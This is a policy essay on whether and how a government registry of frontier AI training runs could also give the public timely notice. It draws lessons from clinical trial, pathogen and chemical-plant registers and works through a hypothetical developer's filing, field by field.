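Clinical trial registries come closest to a register built for public notice. The United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, after Congress passed a law to help people with serious illnesses find trials they could join. Registries soon became just as important for revealing trials that went unpublished. Researchers and drug companies could run several trials and publish only the ones that went well, which made treatments look better to doctors than the full results would. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children. The same year, leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient.

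Trials must be registered early to serve both purposes, because patients can't join a trial that has finished and a sponsor that has seen the data can't credibly say which result it was looking for. Since 2007, US law has required sponsors of the trials it covers to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Anyone can read what they file, including the treatment, the planned number of participants and the main outcome the researchers intend to measure. Results are normally due a year after the researchers finish collecting data on that outcome.

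Some commercially sensitive trials are an exception. A company testing a medical device that regulators haven't yet approved must still register the trial on time, but the registry normally withholds the public entry until the device is approved, so officials get the information before the public does.

### How many sponsors comply

*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, 2020) is the fullest study of compliance. It covers the 4,209 trials whose results fell due under the law between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors had reported 41% on time and 64% by the date of the study. Drug companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any.

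The study shows whether sponsors reported results, but not whether those results were accurate. It covers an early period, when many sponsors were new to the rules. It also uses only the registry's entries, so it doesn't count unregistered trials as failures.

Clinical trials are often registered late. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* looked at 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017 and found that researchers had registered only 64% in advance, so patients and doctors had no notice of the rest when they began. Results appeared in the registry for 46% of the trials, and 81% had been reported somewhere within five years, counting journal articles and conference abstracts.

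Much of the gap comes from the law's narrow scope. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that the registry held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, most of them not covered by the law, including observational studies and the earliest drug trials. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials without results in October 2020, only four of which were breaking US law. The count of four is probably too low, because a federal court had just extended the law to older trials and the tracking tool the study used didn't yet reflect the change.

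Outsiders could do this counting because the entries were public. Goldacre's group at Oxford runs a website that names sponsors with overdue results. If the registry had been confidential, only the agency could have produced the figures, and it had little reason to publicize that it wasn't fining anyone.

### Results before and after registration

Registration may also have changed what trials find. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones.

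The most likely explanation is that registration stopped researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. About half of the later trials found a benefit on some other measure, which researchers might have reported as the main result if they had been free to choose. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. For example, ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which left less room for new drugs to help. The sample is also small and comes from one branch of medicine.

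The lesson for AI is mainly about tests. If Marlpit filed a list of its planned safety tests in February, it would be harder for the company to report only the ones that went well. Filing a start date or a compute figure doesn't limit what the company can say afterwards in the same way.

Training runs are much shorter than most trials. A three-week grace period matters little in a three-year trial, but it would let Marlpit file on 22 March, almost a quarter of the way through its run. Results reported a year after the run ended might describe a model that the company had already replaced. Trial sponsors also give up less by registering, because they already have to advertise for patients. Marlpit recruits nobody from the public and could train Marl-1 while disclosing almost nothing.

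Enforcement ought to be easier for AI because one official could telephone every large developer in an afternoon. No agency can telephone every source of registered clinical trials. Kirillova (2012), in *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*, counted 118,602 registered trials by January 2012, from about 9,000 sources.

### The pathogen register: built for control

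The US register of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens grew out of a 1995 case in which Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with white-supremacist connections, bought plague bacteria by mail order. Congress responded by regulating transfers of the most dangerous organisms. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, a new law also required laboratories to register if they merely possessed an organism or toxin on an official list.

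The registry is meant to keep these materials away from people who might misuse them. Laboratories tell the government what they hold, who has access and how they keep it safe. McKernon and colleagues note that officials inspect laboratories to confirm this information and run background checks on key people. Laboratories must also report any theft, loss or release.

The 2002 law bars the federal agencies involved from disclosing, under freedom-of-information law, which organisms a laboratory holds, where the laboratory is, or how it secures them. The agencies can't use the ban to withhold this information from Congress. Since 2016 they have published yearly totals of registered laboratories and incidents without naming the laboratories, so residents can't find out whether a nearby laboratory is registered.

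The effect of the secrecy is hard to measure because nobody can count the thefts it may have prevented. The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory. Keeping the list secret doesn't stop insiders, who already know where the pathogens are stored. Background checks and access controls are meant to stop them, and would work just as well if the names were public.

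Outsiders have also found problems that officials missed. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis in a registered laboratory, and the university didn't report it. The Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, uncovered the infection the following year by requesting documents under Texas's public-records law, which the federal ban on disclosure didn't cover. Federal officials then suspended the university's work with listed organisms, and it later paid a $1 million penalty.

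In 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland discovered that supposedly dead anthrax spores from the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah were alive. Dugway was registered and had been sending out such spores for years. The rules for live anthrax didn't apply to dead spores, so Dugway had sent shipments to many laboratories that weren't on the register.

Like a register of training runs, this one has few filers, and each holds something that a thief would want and could reproduce. Bacteria grow from a tiny sample and model weights copy perfectly, so an inspector who finds nothing missing can't rule out theft. The case for keeping security arrangements secret therefore applies well to training runs too.

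The case for hiding names is weaker for AI than for pathogens, because the public can see which companies sell frontier models but may not know that a university stores plague bacteria. Most pathogen laboratories also stay in the same place for decades, so a published address would help a thief for that long. The dates of Marlpit's run are most useful to a saboteur for about ninety days, although Marl-1's weights remain worth stealing afterwards. The pathogen register offers almost no guidance on trade secrets, because commercial rivalry had little to do with the decision to close it.

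### Chemical accidents and reading rooms

The accident plans that US chemical plants file are an intermediate case. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people living nearby. Congress later required American plants with large amounts of listed dangerous chemicals to prepare accident plans and submit them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It wanted to make the plants safer and to let emergency services and neighbours know what might happen.

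A plan lists the plant's chemicals, its accidents over the past five years and what it does to prevent others. It also describes the worst case, including how far a toxic cloud could travel and how many people live within that distance. The EPA meant to put all of this on the internet in 1999, but the FBI and others warned that this would let anyone in the world search for the plants where an attack could kill the most people.

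Congress blocked the release of the worst-case analyses for a year and asked for two studies. The Justice Department assessed how much publication would help terrorists, and the EPA assessed how much it would encourage plants to reduce their risks. In August 2000 the two agencies kept most of each plan open to the public but put the worst-case details in at least fifty government reading rooms, where visitors have to show identification and may take notes but not make copies.

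A visitor can read the details for every plant in the area where they live or work, plus ten plants a month anywhere in the country. People can therefore read about all the plants that could hurt them, while an attacker has trouble comparing the rest. Reading 12,000 plans at ten a month would take a hundred years. The EPA also offered a lookup that told residents whether an address might be in a danger zone. That works because people know their own address. They could not look up an unannounced AI model the same way, because they would not know its name.

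As with pathogens, there's no good way to show that the reading rooms prevented an attack. They clearly make the information harder to get, since a resident may have to travel to another city during office hours to read a few pages. Access to the more open part has also been unstable. The EPA took the plans off its website after the attacks of September 2001, launched a new public search tool in 2024 and removed it in 2025.

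Even a complete plan can miss the danger. A fertiliser depot in West, Texas, had filed a plan for a possible ammonia leak, but in 2013 its stock of ammonium nitrate exploded and killed fifteen people. Ammonium nitrate wasn't on the list of chemicals that required a plan, so the worst case in the filing didn't involve it. A compute threshold can likewise miss a dangerous model that falls below it.

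The reading rooms' rules would suit an AI registry badly if copied unchanged. They protect information because there are too many plants for a visitor to read about them all quickly. If companies registered twenty training runs a year, a visitor limited to ten a month could read them all in two months, and a rival could copy out every compute figure by hand. The preference for local readers doesn't fit model releases, because a chemical cloud reaches a few kilometres and Marlpit can release its model everywhere on the same day. That preference would make sense for information about the data centre's noise, water and power, which affect neighbours most.

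## Whether a registry built for government can also inform the public

Congress wrote the rules for chemical accident plans with both officials and neighbours in mind. The people who have designed AI registries mostly had officials in mind, and there is a tidy argument that such a registry can't inform anyone else:

1. A record gives public notice only if strangers can find it, in time to respond and with enough detail to act on.
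2. A registry for officials has to be confidential, because otherwise developers won't file everything officials need.
3. Strangers can't find a confidential record, so its timing and its detail are no use to them either.
4. A registry for officials therefore gives the public no notice.

### Where the argument fails

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The first premise is hard to fault. When people learn of a run without a registry, as they did when Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, the company is informing them.

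Officials who read a confidential filing can still warn people. If the developer Marlpit tells the government in February that it expects its model Marl-1 to be very good at finding software flaws, a cyber agency could advise hospitals to install their updates by August, without naming Marlpit. But this works only if an official thinks to warn hospitals.

The second premise is the weak one, because it assumes that a filing must be either entirely public or entirely confidential. McKernon and colleagues list the facts that could be hazardous to publish, including the location of hardware, the people with access to a model, its design, its compute and the results of capability tests. The list doesn't include the developer's name or the existence of a run. They also say that a private registry would have practical advantages, since it would attract less public scrutiny, raise fewer legal problems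 and meet less resistance from AI companies. Those advantages would appeal to a government that wanted a registry quickly, but they are no reason to think Marlpit would tell officials less if its name were published.

Governments have other ways to get full filings. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests legal penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors to help detect it. The argument therefore counts only against a registry that keeps every field secret.

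### What the main proposals keep confidential

Gillian Hadfield co-wrote both of the main registry proposals. In the 2023 essay, she and her colleagues complain that the public can't see enough, yet their plan sends disclosures to government. They contrast it with the draft of the EU's AI Act at the time, which would have put details of large models in a public database.

In the essay's proposal, developers would disclose only to governments, under duties of confidentiality that would protect trade secrets "while sharing other information with the public". The wording is ambiguous, but the most natural reading is that only governments would receive the filing, and officials could then share whatever isn't a trade secret. A government could publish a list of registered developers on that basis, but the essay doesn't require this or specify which facts the government would share or when.

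The proposal is just as loose about timing. Hadfield and colleagues want governments to know who is training large models, but they set no filing deadline, and their ban on unregistered models covers only deployment and use. Marlpit could train Marl-1 all spring and register it in late August, too late for a school to prepare even if the government published the entry that day.

Two passages in McKernon and colleagues don't quite agree. In discussing confidentiality, they would let only approved people in government read the entries. The "sole exception" would be a portal where consumers can check whether a particular model is registered. A few pages earlier, in discussing requiring business customers to check that models are registered, they call for a "publicly available and easily searchable database" of registered models. They compare it to the US Food and Drug Administration's database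 of approved drugs, which anyone can browse alphabetically without knowing any drug's name.

The two passages fit together if the searchable database is just a search box. McKernon and colleagues probably meant this, because only the stricter passage deals directly with secrecy. A legislature that copied the proposal would still have to choose between a search box and a more open database, and a search box would rule out most public notice. Even the more open database would give notice late, since developers register only before public release. McKernon and colleagues leave room for change, since they want the registry to be confidential "initially" and think governments should eventually see into models during development.

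Kolt and colleagues, again including Hadfield, separate readers into more groups. Only government would receive information about current and upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards, and the general public is not among the recipients. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* comes closest on timing. Under its proposal, companies would start by notifying the government of planned frontier runs, and later they might have to make a structured case that a run was safe, or even obtain approval. The notices would arrive early enough to inform a school, but they would go to government.

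### Looking up a name and reading a list

A lookup suits the hospital-software firm, which already has the name Marl-1, but a result of "not registered" can be ambiguous. McKernon and colleagues would require customers to check only models big enough to need registering, so the result could mean that Marlpit has broken the law or that Marl-1 is too small to need registering. The firm would have to ask Marlpit which is true.

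Members of the public can sometimes learn of a new model from a lookup, but only by guessing its name. After Marl-1, a reporter could search the portal for "Marl-2" every morning until the answer changed. This would stop working if Marlpit registered its models under codenames. McKernon and colleagues also want each model to have a unique identifier. If the registry numbered its entries in order and let people search by number, anyone could start at 1 and quickly rebuild the whole list. A government that wants to keep the list secret would need random identifiers.

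Nobody has to guess when a list is published, but whether the list gives notice depends on what it contains. A stranger will be able to learn of Marlpit from the list that the New York State Senate's section 1428 requires, but not of the run that Marlpit began in March.

### Designs that try to serve both purposes

Several designs would let officials keep full filings while giving other people something. They do very differently on the three conditions for notice.

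| Design | Can a stranger find the run? | In time to respond? | With enough detail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public entry taken from a fuller filing | Yes, if the entries form a list | Yes, if developers file early and officials publish at once | Enough for a reporter; enough for a school only if it covers expected abilities |
| Publication after a delay | Yes, once the delay ends | Depends on the delay and on the reader | Possibly more, because some facts become less sensitive |
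| Combined figures for all developers | No, only that some runs took place | Rarely, if the report is yearly | Enough for debates about policy, but not for preparing for a model |
| Report to a legislature or independent body | Only if the recipient may speak publicly | Yes for the recipient, if the report is prompt | Yes for the recipient |

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the first design for models that companies use on their own sensitive work, such as AI research. Regulators and trusted evaluators would receive the details, and the public would get a high-level report. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of these models changed significantly. They could save effort by redacting the confidential summaries that California and New York already require.

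This would help some of Marlpit's readers. Its staff start using Marl-1 in June, which is surely a significant change, so a public report could appear almost three months before the release. Charnock and colleagues would prioritize four disclosures, including how far internal models differ in ability from public ones, for example at hacking. A hospital's security team would want to know this. But anyone who objected to the training run would hear of it too late, because the reports cover models already in use.

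A registry could do the same thing earlier. Marlpit would fill in one form in February. A few marked fields would go straight onto a public list and the rest would go to officials, so nobody would have to redact anything. Charnock and colleagues might be uneasy about this, since they count knowledge of a new pre-training run well before release as sensitive business information. They also let companies decide, for now, what goes in the public version, which a registry shouldn't do if readers are meant to compare entries.

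### How long a delay can be

Charnock and colleagues suggest that regulators learn one sensitive fact, how an internal model relates to the company's public ones, shortly before everyone else. A training run leaves little time for such a delay. If Marlpit files on 1 February, a 30-day delay makes the entry public on 3 March, just after the run begins. A 90-day delay makes it public on 2 May, when Marlpit has used about two-thirds of its chip time, and a 180-day delay makes it public on 31 July, when the school has a month left.

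Tying publication to an event would make more sense. If the entry became public when the main run ended, in late May, a saboteur couldn't use it to plan an interruption, and the school would still have three months. A thief could still use it, because the weights are finished by then. People who wanted to stop the run would learn of it too late, so a legislature that cares about them can't choose this delay.

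### Combined figures

California's first combined report on safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official listing of the reports, names the Legislature as the recipient. It also has a column for a web link to each report, so the public will probably be able to read them.

A similar report on training runs might state how many began during the year and how much compute they used, which would help people debating thresholds or the pace of AI development. But Marlpit's run would not appear until the following January, four months after Marl-1 went on sale. Quarterly figures would be better. If an April report showed that three large runs had begun since New Year, a school could expect new models by autumn, though it would not know who was developing them or how good they would be.

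Anonymous reporting may not hide which company a report describes. Kolt and colleagues suggest it to protect developers' reputations, but concede that readers can sometimes identify a developer from the evaluations it ran.

### Telling a legislature

Under California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the emergency office or the attorney general "may" send individual incident reports to the Legislature, and must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security when doing so. Only the yearly combined report has to go to the Legislature. CalMatters (2025) goes further than the statute when it says that incident reports will go to legislators and the governor instead of the public, perhaps with trade secrets removed.

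New York's yearly report sensibly goes to the governor's opponents as well as the governor's allies. Under section 1422, as the New York State Senate publishes it, the recipients include the minority leaders of both houses and the senior minority member of one committee in each.

A federal bill would require much faster reporting. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require certain developers to report to the Commerce Department. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that they would have seven days after discovering certain dangerous incidents, and that the department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. The bill covers incidents, but a legislature could also require news of training runs to be passed on within 48 hours.

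Legislators, unlike teachers, can summon the officials who read a filing and ask why they did nothing, which is a good reason to tell legislators about filings even if the public also has a list. But telling legislators doesn't inform the public, since a legislator who has to keep Marlpit's filing secret can't warn the schools in the district.

Independent experts have the same problem unless they can publish. The experts in Kolt and colleagues' scheme would advise developers and government. METR has had more freedom. Charnock and colleagues mention a 2026 risk report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. An outside body with that kind of access and a right to publish could give the public a trustworthy account of what the models can do. But that account would come after training, and companies can decline to take part next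 time.

### Would developers tell officials less?

People who want a closed registry may fear that making part of it public would lead companies to tell the government less in the confidential part. A lawyer at Marlpit who expects reporters to read a form will remove detail from it. Worse, the company may avoid learning things it would have to disclose. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety results could deter some developers from testing rigorously, and Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own governance too closely. Officials would then lose information too, because Marlpit would have no results to give them from tests it didn't run.

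But Kolt and colleagues are worried about legal liability, which even a confidential filing can create, because the regulator still sees any bad result. They suggest protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme, which would help whether or not the filings were public.

The objection also applies more to written descriptions than to simple facts. A lawyer can make a paragraph about safety tests vague without making it false, which is hard to do with a start date. If the public part is short and the law clearly keeps the rest closed, Marlpit has little reason to be less candid in the closed part. Anthropic's August risk report is some evidence for this. The company wrote a public version and a private one, and it was franker in the private one about how fast its research was speeding up. But Anthropic volunteered for that arrangement, and a more reluctant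 company might behave differently.

### A closed registry as an excuse

California's experience supports the opposite worry, that a confidential channel will replace publication. An earlier version of SB 53 required developers to publish risk assessments of models they used internally. A California State Assembly bill analysis lists the amendments that removed this requirement and had developers send confidential summaries to the emergency office instead, which was an easy compromise for legislators.

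The confidential option may not have caused the loss. The same set of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The amendments were weakening the bill throughout, and legislators might have dropped the assessments altogether without the confidential option.

Companies can use a closed registry in the same way. When a reporter asks about Marl-1, Marlpit can reply that it has told the government everything the law requires, and say nothing more. Public-records exemptions make this easier when they cover whole documents. If an exempt report includes a start date, the public can't get that date from officials, even if Marlpit would willingly have announced it. Exempting only particular fields would avoid this. The law could also state that reporting a fact confidentially never excuses a company from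 a separate duty to publish it.

### Opening the registry later

Both main proposals put off the question of publication, which is politically convenient. But publishing a filing that a company made in confidence is a secondary use, meaning a use other than the one for which officials collected the information. Suppose Marlpit files in 2027 and the legislature opens the registry to the public in 2029. The filing may include both the training run's start date and a candid paragraph about a failed safety test. If officials published all of it, they would break a promise of confidentiality, and other developers would have reason to be less candid in their next filings.

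The public would get little advance notice in return, because Marl-1 would by then have been on sale for nearly two years. Researchers might learn something from the old entries, and officials could release those with the developer's consent. Otherwise, it would be fairer to apply the new rule only to new filings.

Separating the fields from the start would be better still. Even a legislature that isn't ready to publish anything could specify in the first law which fields it may publish later and how much notice developers would get. Marlpit would then know the risk of disclosure when it filed.

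Waiting would also make public access harder to secure. McKernon and colleagues are probably right that a private registry would be easier to enact, since companies would resist it less. But a government that starts with one has to seek public access later as a separate measure, over the objections of companies that have grown used to secrecy. It would have more concessions to offer them while it was still negotiating the whole scheme.

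### Four hard cases

If a public agency trains a large model, the registry's officials may receive a filing from their own colleagues or no filing at all. The New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026), section 1426 of the same law, exempts universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI, and exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium, without that limit. Route Fifty's *New York governor pledges to ‘shape the trajectory’ of AI development* (2024) reports that the governor proposed a $400 million investment in the consortium. At Marlpit's prices, about a third of that would rent enough chips for a run like Marl-1's.

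Empire AI probably wouldn't have to register anyway, because it is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue. But the exemption also frees it from reporting safety incidents, which the law requires of frontier developers of any size. This seems the wrong way round, because a public body has weaker grounds for claiming trade secrets and residents are paying for the work. A government that expects companies to disclose their training runs should also disclose its own. The EU's highest court, in the case about company owners, likewise treated transparency as a principle mainly for public bodies.

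Suppose Marlpit trains a classified model for an intelligence agency. No public list can include the run, and the registry's staff may not have the clearance to read the filing. Kolt and colleagues allow for such cases by suggesting that developers could show some information to only some parts of government. A legislative committee that already handles secrets could receive any information the registry's staff can't see.

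The list should at least state that it leaves out classified runs. Otherwise readers will assume it is complete, and anyone who adds up the entries will get the wrong total. Whether to publish the number of omitted runs is a harder question, because a foreign government could infer from a change from zero to one that a programme exists.

Marlpit registers a training run in February, starts it in March and cancels it in mid-April, halfway through. The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would never have an entry for this run, because the model never reaches the public. A registry that required early filing would have an entry, and officials would have to decide what to do with it.

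If Marlpit stops the run halfway, the registry should keep the entry and mark it as terminated, as ClinicalTrials.gov does for trials that stop early. A college that had begun changing its courses needs to know that the model isn't coming. At the halfway point Marlpit has used only 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold, so the entry would stay only if the rule counted planned compute rather than compute used. The reason for stopping may matter more to officials than anything else in the filing. If the chips kept failing, hardly anyone needs to know, but if the half-trained model behaved dangerously, officials should ask what Marlpit has done with it.

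If Marlpit doesn't register a run, officials have no filing to read or publish. Making part of the registry public could help the government here. Marlpit's engineers and the company that rents it the chips know about the run, but if the registry is closed, they can't tell whether Marlpit has filed. An engineer who knows the model's name would only need to look it up, provided the filing was due before training. If it isn't due until release, a missing entry before then doesn't show that Marlpit failed to file on time. The chip company may not know the model's name, but it knows its customer, so it could check a list of current runs for Marlpit.

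## Who should see which part of an entry

A chip company checking whether its customer has registered needs to see the customer's name on a list, but not its test results or the address of the data centre. Most people with a good reason to read part of Marlpit's filing have no reason to read the rest, so a legislature has to decide who may see each fact.

One way to decide who should see what is to ask, for each reader and each fact, whether the registry would fail at its stated purpose if that reader didn't have that fact. Suppose the purpose is to let officials question developers and warn other agencies before a model exists. Registry staff need Marlpit's name, because they can't question it if they don't know it is planning a run. They don't need the street address of its data centre. A cyber agency that has to protect the site does need the address, but it has little use for the list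 of laboratories that will test the model.

This test is stricter than asking whether a fact would be useful, because almost any fact is useful to somebody. But it works only if the registry's purpose is narrow. If its legal purpose is "to promote AI safety", an official can claim to need everything in the registry.

### Eight facts to share before training

Belfield lists eight things a developer could share before a large run: the expected dates, the expected compute, a description of the training data, the expected capability, plans for monitoring the model during training, the cluster's location, the security measures, and who will evaluate the model. Belfield doesn't expect this to be much of a burden, because companies already hold the information. That is surely true of dates and chips, which Marlpit has to settle before it can reserve anything. It is less certain for capability, where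 Marlpit may have little more than a rough forecast.

For five of the eight (dates, compute, data, expected capability and location), Belfield identifies a public benefit and a commercial cost but does not say which matters more, writing each time that the two "must be weighed against one another".

Dates and compute would help people prepare, but they also give rivals clues about a company's costs and release plans, information that competition authorities sometimes treat as sensitive.

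The data description would cover how much biological sequence data the developer is using and how it guards against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data. Officials could use this to judge whether the model might help someone make a biological weapon or whether criminals might have tampered with it. Companies object that their datasets give them an advantage over rivals, and some have paid for exclusive material.

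Expected capability includes whether the model will come close to a risk threshold, such as one of the safety levels that companies set for themselves. The entry for location also covers how much computing power the cluster has, where its energy comes from and who owns it, so that officials know whom to call. If publishing the full details would increase the risk of an attack, Belfield would send them only to governments and other trusted parties.

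Belfield gives firmer answers for the other three. Training can produce surprises, so people outside the company have reason to ask how the company would notice one. It could publish its monitoring plans, but "carefully calibrated" so that they don't point attackers to a weakness. The public would get only a verdict on the company's security. Governments would get the details, partly because companies may need their help to reach the highest level of protection, which involves vetting staff and restricting access to hardware. Belfield sees little reason to hide evaluators' names, because companies usually publish them after training and there are so few evaluators that an attacker could guess.

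Kolt and colleagues would treat security information differently. They would also share descriptions of security standards and staff screening with vetted experts and other developers, but developers would receive this material only if they contributed their own. Belfield warns that competitors who exchange commercially sensitive details directly may raise competition concerns, and suggests going through a third party or a government process. Belfield's approach is better for Marlpit's own arrangements, because a rival can learn which kinds of security measures work well without learning which ones Marlpit uses.

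### An entry for officials only

Belfield's list doesn't include the developer's name, presumably because everyone knows who is sharing the information. That can't be assumed in a registry, so the table adds the name. Marlpit files in February. The registry's only purpose is to tell government officials about large runs early enough for them to question the developer, arrange tests and warn other agencies.

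| Fact | Registry staff | Other agencies | Other states or countries | Vetted researchers | Buyers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | Marlpit, Marl-1 | Marlpit, Marl-1 | Marlpit, if they regulate it too | Both, if the government hires them to test | "Registered" or "not registered", if the law makes buyers check | Nothing |
| Dates | 1 March to 29 May | Cyber agency: exact dates | First half of the year | When testing starts | Nothing | Nothing |
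| Compute | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training data | Sources, amount, any biological data | Biosecurity agency: biological data | Nothing | Biological data, if they test for that | Nothing | Nothing |
| Expected capability | Full forecast | Abilities the agency must prepare for | Warnings of dangerous abilities | Abilities they will test | Nothing | Nothing |
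| Monitoring plans | Full plan | Nothing | Nothing | Full plan, if the government hires them to review it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cluster | Owner, size and state | Cyber agency: address | Country or state | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Security | Overall level | Cyber agency: full details | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Evaluators | Names and weeks of testing | Nothing | Names, if they plan their own tests | Their own schedule | Nothing | Nothing |

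Registry staff don't see the whole entry. They need to know whether Marlpit's security is adequate, but only the cyber agency needs to know how the doors and passwords work. Kolt and colleagues similarly suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies receive the information in their own fields.

"Other agencies" also covers bodies with different jobs. In New York, the financial regulator keeps the register and the attorney general pursues violations. The attorney general's staff need to know who has filed and when. They need Marlpit's monitoring plan only if they suspect that Marlpit has broken a monitoring rule, and then they can ask for it.

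The last column is empty because the registry's purpose doesn't require the public to see any part of an entry. Legislators who find that unacceptable should write into the law a second purpose that does require it.

### An entry that also gives notice

If the law also says that people outside government should hear of a large run early enough, and in enough detail, to prepare for the model or object to it, the officials' three columns stay the same but the others change a good deal.

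| Fact | Vetted researchers | Buyers and everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | Marlpit, Marl-1 | Marlpit is planning a large run; a lookup for Marl-1 |
| Dates | 1 March to 29 May | Starts in the first quarter, ends in the second |
| Compute | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Training data | Sources and amount | Broad kinds of source, such as web pages or user data |
| Expected capability | Full forecast | A few plain sentences |
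| Monitoring plans | Full plan | A short outline without technical detail |
| Cluster | Owner and size | State and main energy source |
| Security | Overall level | Whether it meets the company's commitments |
| Evaluators | Names, access and dates | Names and weeks of testing |

The added purpose settles part of the balance that Belfield leaves open. If the law is meant to give people a chance to prepare, officials can't keep expected capability entirely secret, because a hospital can't prepare for an ability it hasn't heard of. They can keep the forecast to themselves if the law is meant only to let outsiders know a run exists. The test doesn't determine how much commercial harm to accept in return for disclosure, so a legislature still has to decide that.

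Publishing the compute band reveals nothing new, because Marlpit's presence on a list of runs above 10^26 operations already shows that its run is above that threshold. The exact figure would help hardly anyone who wants to prepare. The state and energy source are the weakest items in the public column. They help people who object to the emissions, and a legislature that had other responses in mind could drop them without losing much.

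Deciding who should see the training data is harder. A novelist who objects to a company training on novels has to hear about it before the run, because the company can't easily take a book out of a finished model. The novelist may learn too little if the entry gives only broad kinds of source, but rivals would learn a lot from a list of titles. Companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training content, but only when the model reaches the market, which is too late for the novelist.

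Vetted researchers gain the most, because someone outside government must be able to check whether Marlpit's plain sentences match its full forecast. They also need the exact compute, because they should question a forecast of modest progress from an enormous run. They should be free to publish their conclusions, but not the underlying figures.

Buyers need no more from the registry than everyone else, because they can ask Marlpit. Under the *Transparency Chapter* of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, companies that sign up give firms building on their models the information those firms need, and normally answer further requests within 14 days.

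### Rougher versions of a fact

Many entries in the public column are less precise versions of what officials see. A good public version leaves out the details that would do harm but still tells readers what they need to know.

| Exact fact | Rougher version | Who can still use it | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 operations | Between 10^26 and 10^27 | People debating thresholds | The cost, anywhere from about $110 million to $1.1 billion at Marlpit's prices |
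| 1 March | First quarter | Schools and reporters | The day a saboteur should aim for |
| Street address | Texas | Researchers estimating emissions | Which building to break into |
| Forecast scores on hacking tests | "Much better than released models at finding software flaws" | Hospital security teams | How far ahead of its rivals Marlpit expects to be |

The EU already does this for different groups of officials. Companies that sign the code can fill in a *Model Documentation Form*, which has columns for the AI Office, national authorities and firms that build on the model. The AI Office can obtain training compute to two significant figures, so Marlpit would write 1.2 × 10^26. National authorities can obtain only the order of magnitude, 10^26, and the firms get no figure. For training time, the AI Office can obtain the number of days, and national authorities can obtain a range such as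 one to three months. The form gives no early warning, because Marlpit would complete it when it put Marl-1 on the market, but a registry could use the same columns in February.

However, a reader can combine rough figures to get a more precise one. The form also lets national authorities see the number of training tokens to one significant figure, 4 × 10^13, and the model's size in bands. Marlpit's 500 billion parameters fall exactly on the edge of two bands. If it ticks the lower one, 100 to 500 billion, then multiplying the largest possible size by the largest possible number of tokens, and then by six, gives at most 1.35 × 10^26 operations. The reported order of magnitude means the total is at least 10^26. An official who was meant to see the main run's compute only to the nearest power of ten can therefore work it out to within about a third.

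The same official can also see how much energy the training used, to two significant figures. Marlpit's chips alone used 4.7 × 10^4 megawatt-hours, and anyone who knows which chips they were can calculate the compute from that figure. This hardly matters among officials who are bound to secrecy, but if the figure were on a public list, Marlpit's rivals would quickly do the calculation.

The date on which an entry appears can also reveal when a run will start. If companies must file thirty days before they start, and the office posts each filing at once, an entry that appears on 30 January points to a run starting on 1 March, even if the entry lists the start only as "first quarter". Posting new entries once a month would make the start date harder to infer.

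Less precise details protect the largest projects less well. Texas has many data centres that draw 22 megawatts, as Marlpit does, so naming the state gives a thief little help. It has far fewer that draw a gigawatt, so naming the state would make one of those easier to find.

### Keeping readers to their part

A table of access rules protects information only as far as the law enforces those rules. The greatest risk may come from a reader nobody anticipated, such as an agency that wants the information for another purpose.

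In a similar case now in court, 21 states and the District of Columbia accuse the Trump administration of illegally pressuring the nonprofit that runs a database of commercial drivers, according to Law360's *States Say DOT Illegally Sought 17M CDL Driver Records*. They allege that the administration threatened to cut funding unless the nonprofit handed over millions of Social Security numbers for immigration enforcement. *Blue states seek to stop DHS from accessing commercial driver's license database* (Robles, 2026) reports that the states consider the demand part of an effort to build a "nationwide surveillance system".

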